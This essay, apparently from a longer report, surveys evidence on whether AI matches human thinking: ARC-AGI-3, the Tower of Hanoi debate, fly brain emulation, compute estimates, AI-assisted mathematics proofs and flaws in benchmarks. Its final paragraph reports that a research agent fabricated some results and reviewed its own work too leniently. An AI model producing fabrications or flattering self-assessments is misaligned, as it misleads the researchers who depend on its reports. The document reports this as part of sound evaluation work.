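The last two rows differ in what the model may retain. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes, while in the other, the developer's software also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much this affected GPT-5.6's scores. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should succeed in the standard set-up, which also treats all developers' models alike. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second set-up is arguably the closer comparison with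 people.

ARC Prize's human score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public, and counts a game as solvable if at least two people finished it. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says that "100%" on the earlier test also means that at least two people solved each task at least in part.

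By September 2026, the best model also needed fewer actions than people to learn the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it did so for little more than five months. People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for at most 110 games, or at least $170 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

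High scores may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles, since developers could train models for the format once it was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of this using Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, but it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, and it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one odd result might be an isolated lapse, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. The evidence suggests a real gain in general ability, but a smaller one than the ARC-AGI-3 scores imply. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world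 lacks.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Some puzzles have simple rules but are hard because their solutions are long. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

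The reasoning models beat ordinary language models on puzzles of medium size, but above a certain size both types failed completely. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when given the method for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

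Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The test required models to write out every move, and the longest solutions could be too long for them to produce. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models did well. Another puzzle asked models to get pairs of people across a river. Lawsen noticed that this is impossible under the rules with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study had counted these cases as failures.

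The second objection is decisive for the river puzzle. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran it with only solvable cases, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The first objection explains less, because a list of 1,023 moves was within the models' limits. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, the models still had trouble at around eight discs.

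But a small error rate on each move can produce a sudden collapse. A player who gets each move right 99 percent of the time will complete 127 moves without a mistake about 28 percent of the time, and 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, who would surely also make mistakes over that many moves. People catch mistakes by checking their work, and software can do the same. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disc puzzle into single moves, had a language model answer each one several times, and chose each move by vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The original models were unreliable over long sequences, but that limit depended on how people used them.

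### Uneven ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that the pattern of failures matters more than the average score. Models have won gold medals in mathematics competitions and still fail some primary-school problems. They may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded. Mitchell gives an example from another Apple study, in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Models did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant remarks like this one.

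Mitchell thinks such errors show that these systems' models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. A person who is good at one task is often good at similar ones, but we cannot safely assume the same of AI. She suggests that the difference comes from how each learns. People have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text. Mitchell has also called AI a form of "alien intelligence". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes that researchers study it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals.

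Human reasoning is patchy as well. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safer option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as 400 people dying. People also reason worse about abstract rules than familiar ones. Richard Griggs and James Cox showed students four cards and asked which ones they needed to turn over to check a rule. About three-quarters succeeded when the rule concerned the legal drinking age, but none did when it concerned letters and numbers. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues later found that language models are also more accurate when the content of a logical problem fits what people believe.

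These results refute the idea that human reasoning is uniform and independent of subject, but they don't fully answer Mitchell. Hardly anyone would subtract five kiwis from the total because they were small. If people and models fail on different problems, they probably work differently, and users will find it harder to predict when a model will fail. An employer may reasonably prefer a worker who makes more mistakes of a familiar kind to a model that makes fewer but stranger ones.

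None of these experiments can show that a difference is permanent, because they test particular models under particular conditions. Differences can also shrink quickly. In the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1 percent to 81.2 percent during 2026. Mitchell's explanation would imply a more lasting gap if a body, curiosity and concern for consequences turned out to be necessary for reliable reasoning. To test that, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar systems with and without these features, and see whether the strange errors persist only in the systems without them as both groups improve.

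## Attempts to copy a brain in software

Nobody designed the AI models in these experiments to work like a brain. The most direct test of whether software can duplicate human thought would be to copy a brain in software and see whether the copy thinks. Whole brain emulation aims to make such a copy by reproducing a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail.

### Simulation and emulation

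Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for this research distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes. Searle, who compared simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm, used "simulation" for both.

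A language model trained on a woman's diary may learn to write in her style and express her opinions. But if we ask it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. More training on the diary wouldn't help, because the text contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain.

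This is a limit on copying a particular person, but a model that knew nothing of the woman's childhood might still do her job as well as she does.

The advantage of an emulation is that it should behave correctly even in situations nobody has tested. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* compares it to software that lets a laptop run games for the Nintendo 64, an old console. If the software faithfully reproduces the logic of the console's chips, every game will run as it did on the original.

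Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum that includes a complete, verified wiring diagram, many cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. Experts disagree about whether a faithful copy would also have to track individual molecules.

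### Recording, mapping and running a brain

Emulation has three steps: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its connections, and running a model based on both, preferably in a body.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This captures up to a million neurons in a mouse, but usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to distinguish successive spikes in many neurons. Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from every neuron in an animal's brain.

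Recording a whole brain's activity is difficult even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow. He estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second yields only 20 million measurements a second.

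To map the connections between neurons, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

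At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Newer methods may be much cheaper. One swells the tissue until light microscopes can distinguish its synapses, and another labels neurons with coloured proteins to make them easier to trace. Schons thinks these methods and better tracing software could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreaders alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

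The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, several times | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
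| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 cells | Tiny areas, in patients |

To run a brain model, researchers represent each neuron with equations. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a common simple version, incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, and between signals the voltage drifts back to its resting level. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The brain model also needs a real or simulated body, because an animal's movements change what it senses next.

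One graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Schons estimates that the simplest neuron models would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one, and that the chips would spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report, names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier,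 ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### The virtual fly and the digital sphinx

The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which anyone has mapped the whole brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its connectome into a working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and made the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. The model also predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines some behaviour.

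In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how it works:

1. When the fly touches sugar or collects dust, software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
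3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which training has already taught to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's senses then change and the cycle repeats.

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Preserving Hope objects that the brain model only chooses among a few actions, while the controllers produce the walking and grooming movements. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons coordinate leg movements in a real fly. A short script that told the fly to groom when dusty, feed at sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video.

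Eon's own account is more careful than the announcement. In it, the company states that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that activity in the visual system is largely "decorative". Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

*The digital sphinx*, a response to Eon's video by Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues, connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. A worm has no legs, so its brain contains no instructions for walking. The researchers put an artificial neural network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs and trained it by trial and error to imitate a walking fly. After this training, the hybrid walked. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a model contains the right brain, because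 a trainable network between brain and body can learn to produce the movement by itself.

The journal eLife published the study with its reviewers' criticisms. Brunton and colleagues suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they had not tested one. A reviewer also noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, and that the method might fail for behaviour such as navigating by sight. These are reasonable doubts about what the worm's neurons contributed, but even if they are right, a simulated fly's ability to walk doesn't show that its brain is a copy of a real fly's.

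### Models of the whole fly nervous system

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, published September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Google Research describes it in *A connectomics milestone* as the largest brain map to date.

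Within days, people were posting videos of the fly's brain apparently playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had learned a single track, did not generalise to others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task without the connectome. Mineault also notes that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties.

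Two studies from late 2026 used the connectome without training it and compared it with scrambled versions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) modelled a female fly's nervous system and placed the model in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources spread over nine arenas, but only 18 percent when the network was rewired in a way that kept each neuron's number of connections.

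The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known. Seven worked as expected and stopped working after rewiring. One of the others runs from the neuron that triggers an escape jump to the neuron that drives the jumping muscle. The wiring diagram omits the electrical connection that joins these two neurons in a real fly, and the pathway worked once they added it by hand.

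Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran models of both the male and the female nervous system, and was more sceptical about navigation. He rebuilt a published simulated fly that seeks odours, which appears from his description to be the one by Minnick and colleagues, and traced its success to a steering rule that the researchers had written by hand. By his account, the network influenced the outcome only through a single number for how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly.

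In his own models, the fly extended its proboscis (feeding tube) in response to sugar, and its legs resisted being pushed. The sugar response disappeared when he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system but survived when he shuffled them only among neurons of the same type, so it depends on which types of neuron connect but not on exactly which individual neurons do. The resistance reflex survived almost every change he made to the simulated muscles, including replacing them with motors.

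However, neither model could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably without engineered controllers. The models reproduce some of a fly's reflexes and commands, but not the coordination that turns them into ordinary behaviour. They improve on Eon's fly but are still far from being emulations.

### How much compute a brain is worth

Building an AI that performs as well as a brain may take less computing power than copying one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much would be enough to match a brain's performance. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he considers 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations a second a plausible range. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

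The main range comes from estimating how much computation it takes to model the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events a second. If software needs 1 to 100 operations to model each event, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

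Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can perform a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He also made estimates by scaling up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's work, such as recognising images, but gave them less weight because that part may not be typical of the rest.

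All of these figures are for running a system that has the right software and enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers, and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could already do about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and the Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, yet no AI matched people across the board. Computing power alone is therefore not enough, although some forecasters use estimates like these to predict when AI will match people.

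### What success or failure would prove

Central to Landgrebe and Smith's case is the claim that nobody can model a brain well enough to reproduce its intelligence. An emulation of a person that thought as well as the original would refute that claim. If it ran on an ordinary computer and did mathematics as well as the person, it would also be strong evidence against Penrose's view that mathematical understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Searle could still deny that it understood anything. Whether it did might not matter to employers, since software can be copied. Some economists have studied what an economy of emulated workers would be like.

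The digital sphinx shows why behaviour alone would be a weak test of whether such a copy was faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests of how the model responds to controlled interference. For example, researchers could silence the same neurons in an animal and in its model, then check whether both change in the same way.

Emulating a fly would prove less than emulating a person, because a critic could say that human thought needs something flies lack. But it would still show which biological details a model can leave out. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for complete fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so these timelines depend heavily on funding.

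A failed emulation is harder to interpret than a successful one. Critics often point out that scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 and still can't emulate the worm. Schons replies that scientists have never recorded all of its neurons, so they don't know what values to give the model. This is a good explanation for now, but it will become less convincing as the recordings improve. If researchers measured everything they thought relevant and the model still behaved wrongly, they would first look for a missing mechanism, such as an unrecorded chemical signal. Only repeated failure after many such additions would begin to suggest that something in the brain can't be computed.

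Failure to emulate a brain would also not prevent AI from matching people by other means, since developers can train a system to do a task without knowing how a brain does it. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* instead compares AI to glass that sparkles like a diamond. Glass can replace diamond in a chandelier but not in a drill, so the comparison leaves open which tasks, if any, AI will fail.

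## What machines were said to be unable to do, and what they have done

One way to judge which tasks AI will fail is to check how past predictions of failure turned out. A single success refutes the prediction that no machine will ever do a task.

### Turing's list

Turing's 1950 paper lists things that people said no machine would ever do: be kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly, have initiative or a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, make someone fall in love with it, learn from experience, use words properly, think about itself, behave in as many ways as a person, or do something really new. Turing noted that people rarely gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose. He attributed the machines' limited range of behaviour to their small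 memories, since few could store even a thousand digits until shortly before he wrote.

Machines now learn from experience, use words properly, make mistakes and behave in very varied ways. Some users say they have fallen in love with chatbots. Kindness is harder to judge. In experiments by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), people rated an AI model's replies to personal stories as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, but anyone who thinks kindness requires a feeling of concern won't count this as kindness. Falling in love and enjoying strawberries also involve experience, and no performance can show whether a machine has it. Turing thought a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries, but that trying to do so would be idiotic.

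Initiative is a borderline case. AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, can work for hours unaided, but usually on something a user asked for. The doubt that machines can produce anything new goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. AI's recent results in mathematics are the best evidence against that doubt.

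### Dreyfus on skill and know-how

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus defended the limits he proposed for computers by arguing that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good driver brakes without working out that she should, and a chess master sees at a glance which part of the board matters. People pick up this know-how by moving through the world in a body that has needs, and they can't put much of it into words. Writing down more rules doesn't help, because someone has to judge when each rule applies, and rules for making that judgement would need further rules.

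AI research at the time consisted mostly of writing down facts and rules, and its leaders were confident. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Neither had happened by 1968.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how far rules could capture them. He expected computers to handle simple games and fixed patterns, but to manage chess, Go and harder theorems only in part. He thought they could not do "nonformal" activities, such as translating ordinary language, recognising varied or distorted patterns, and solving riddles and problems that need insight.

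Machines have now overcome most of these limits. Dreyfus lost to a chess program, Mac Hack, in 1967. Chatbots translate well and solve riddles, and image software recognises faces at odd angles. His criticism of rule-writing has held up better. In 1984, researchers on the Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand, but after decades of work and millions of entries they had not produced a generally intelligent program. The systems that succeeded learned from examples without anyone stating the rules, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people learn skills.

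In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that a neural network can do without explicit rules, but thought it would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Given what chatbots can do, this looks wrong, at least for language. A defender could say that chatbots borrow their know-how from text written by people with bodies, but that would still mean a machine can get know-how without a body of its own.

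### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus's argument is more convincing for physical skill. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, arose because natural selection has refined animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these very complex skills feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not especially good at it.

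Moravec did not think the gap was permanent. His paradox is about the order in which machines acquire abilities, and that order has largely held so far, since AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before robots that cook and clean were common.

Driving has come furthest. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Housework is harder to automate because no two kitchens are alike. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, with some failures. The winning program in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a test of 50 household tasks in simulated homes, scored 26 percent. Robots have probably improved since.

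One reason for the lag is that the internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of what hands feel and do. Landgrebe and Smith claim that training data for practical skill, much of which is unconscious, could never be made available. But such data can be collected, although doing so is expensive. People can steer robots remotely while sensors record every movement, and robots can record their own attempts.

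### Mathematics

Until November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

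In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proportion of these zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6 to at least 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved a weaker version, and human experts had unpacked the proof. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the weaker version as putting every one of these zeros within 3/8 of where Riemann said they were. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis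 that he had found with Claude.

Other problems were solved in the same six months. In May OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than current methods give.

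Three days after the Riemann announcement, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the same conjecture by Leslie Valiant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the permanent's has no minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Valiant conjectured that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power. A lucky accident is less likely because two companies' systems proved the conjecture on the same day.

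The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already confirmed that Lean's mathematical library states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools showed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

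What the proof shows about AI depends partly on how much Alpöge contributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the system for months, and doubts that it could have succeeded alone. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus is right that nobody simply typed in the problem. But according to a news report summarised by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so AI doesn't always need that much help with open problems.

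Another complaint is that nobody understands the proof, which runs to more than 250,000 pages when written out. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs exist to give people insight they can share, and that a proof too long to grasp fails at this. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has used AI models to draft a 265-page guide, but according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it still rests on 13 statements that the guide doesn't prove. De Toffoli and Duede make a good point about what mathematicians want, but a weaker one about ability, because people had also wanted to find out whether the 167-year-old conjecture was true and had failed. AI has not yet shown that it can explain this proof well, which is a separate ability.

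### Longer and more practical work

Three measurements follow AI's progress on work of different types.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, problems solved | Under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) |
| METR, length of software task completed half the time | About 50 minutes (March 2025) | About 14.5 hours (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

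FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the harder problems before the launch and expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached a score of 94 percent in less than two years.

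METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people take over each task and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve equivalent to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's first study, in 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a model's horizon at 80 percent reliability was about a fifth as long as at 50 percent, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete two-hour tasks four times in five and 50-hour tasks one time in five.

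METR's estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide range, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. Most of the tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals almost 29 hours on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3 percent of the projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each did so on about 21 percent. The best system still fails on most projects, though a year earlier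 the best system failed on nearly all of them.

### How far to trust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that such scores are weak evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems on which the leading systems scored nearly 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign that test material had contaminated the training data.

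Contamination inflates a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark was unreliable, but not whether it overstated or understated the best models' abilities, or by how much. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark built to limit contamination, on which leading models scored about 23 percent at its release. They accept that harder problems caused part of the drop.

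Contamination is difficult to rule out elsewhere too. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination consistently. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, has a different weakness. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result.

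Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a school teaches only what is in the exam, its pupils' marks will rise more than their knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

FrontierMath scores need some caution for the same reason. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems. The Remote Labor Index is less exposed to this problem because nearly all of its projects are private and people judge the results.

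Contamination can't explain the Riemann proof, because there was no finished proof to copy. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude must have learned much of that from its training data, but human mathematicians also learn from the literature. Goodhart's law hardly applies here, because a correct proof solves the problem even if a company chose it for the publicity.

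A company can still choose which successes to announce, and AI might be solving only the famous problems that suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that forecasters had expected it to stay unsolved until 2035. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help.

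### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Proofs are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but mathematics is unusual because a program can check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended tasks, where success is a matter of judgement.

They base this partly on their own tests. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a 2026 study from the same project, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, after forgetting where it had stored some passwords. An agent did much worse at research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade what it wrote. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly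 rejected both of its papers.

A news story from the publisher of *Nature*, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), gives the marks as 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. It ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little, and left much of its time and computing power unused.

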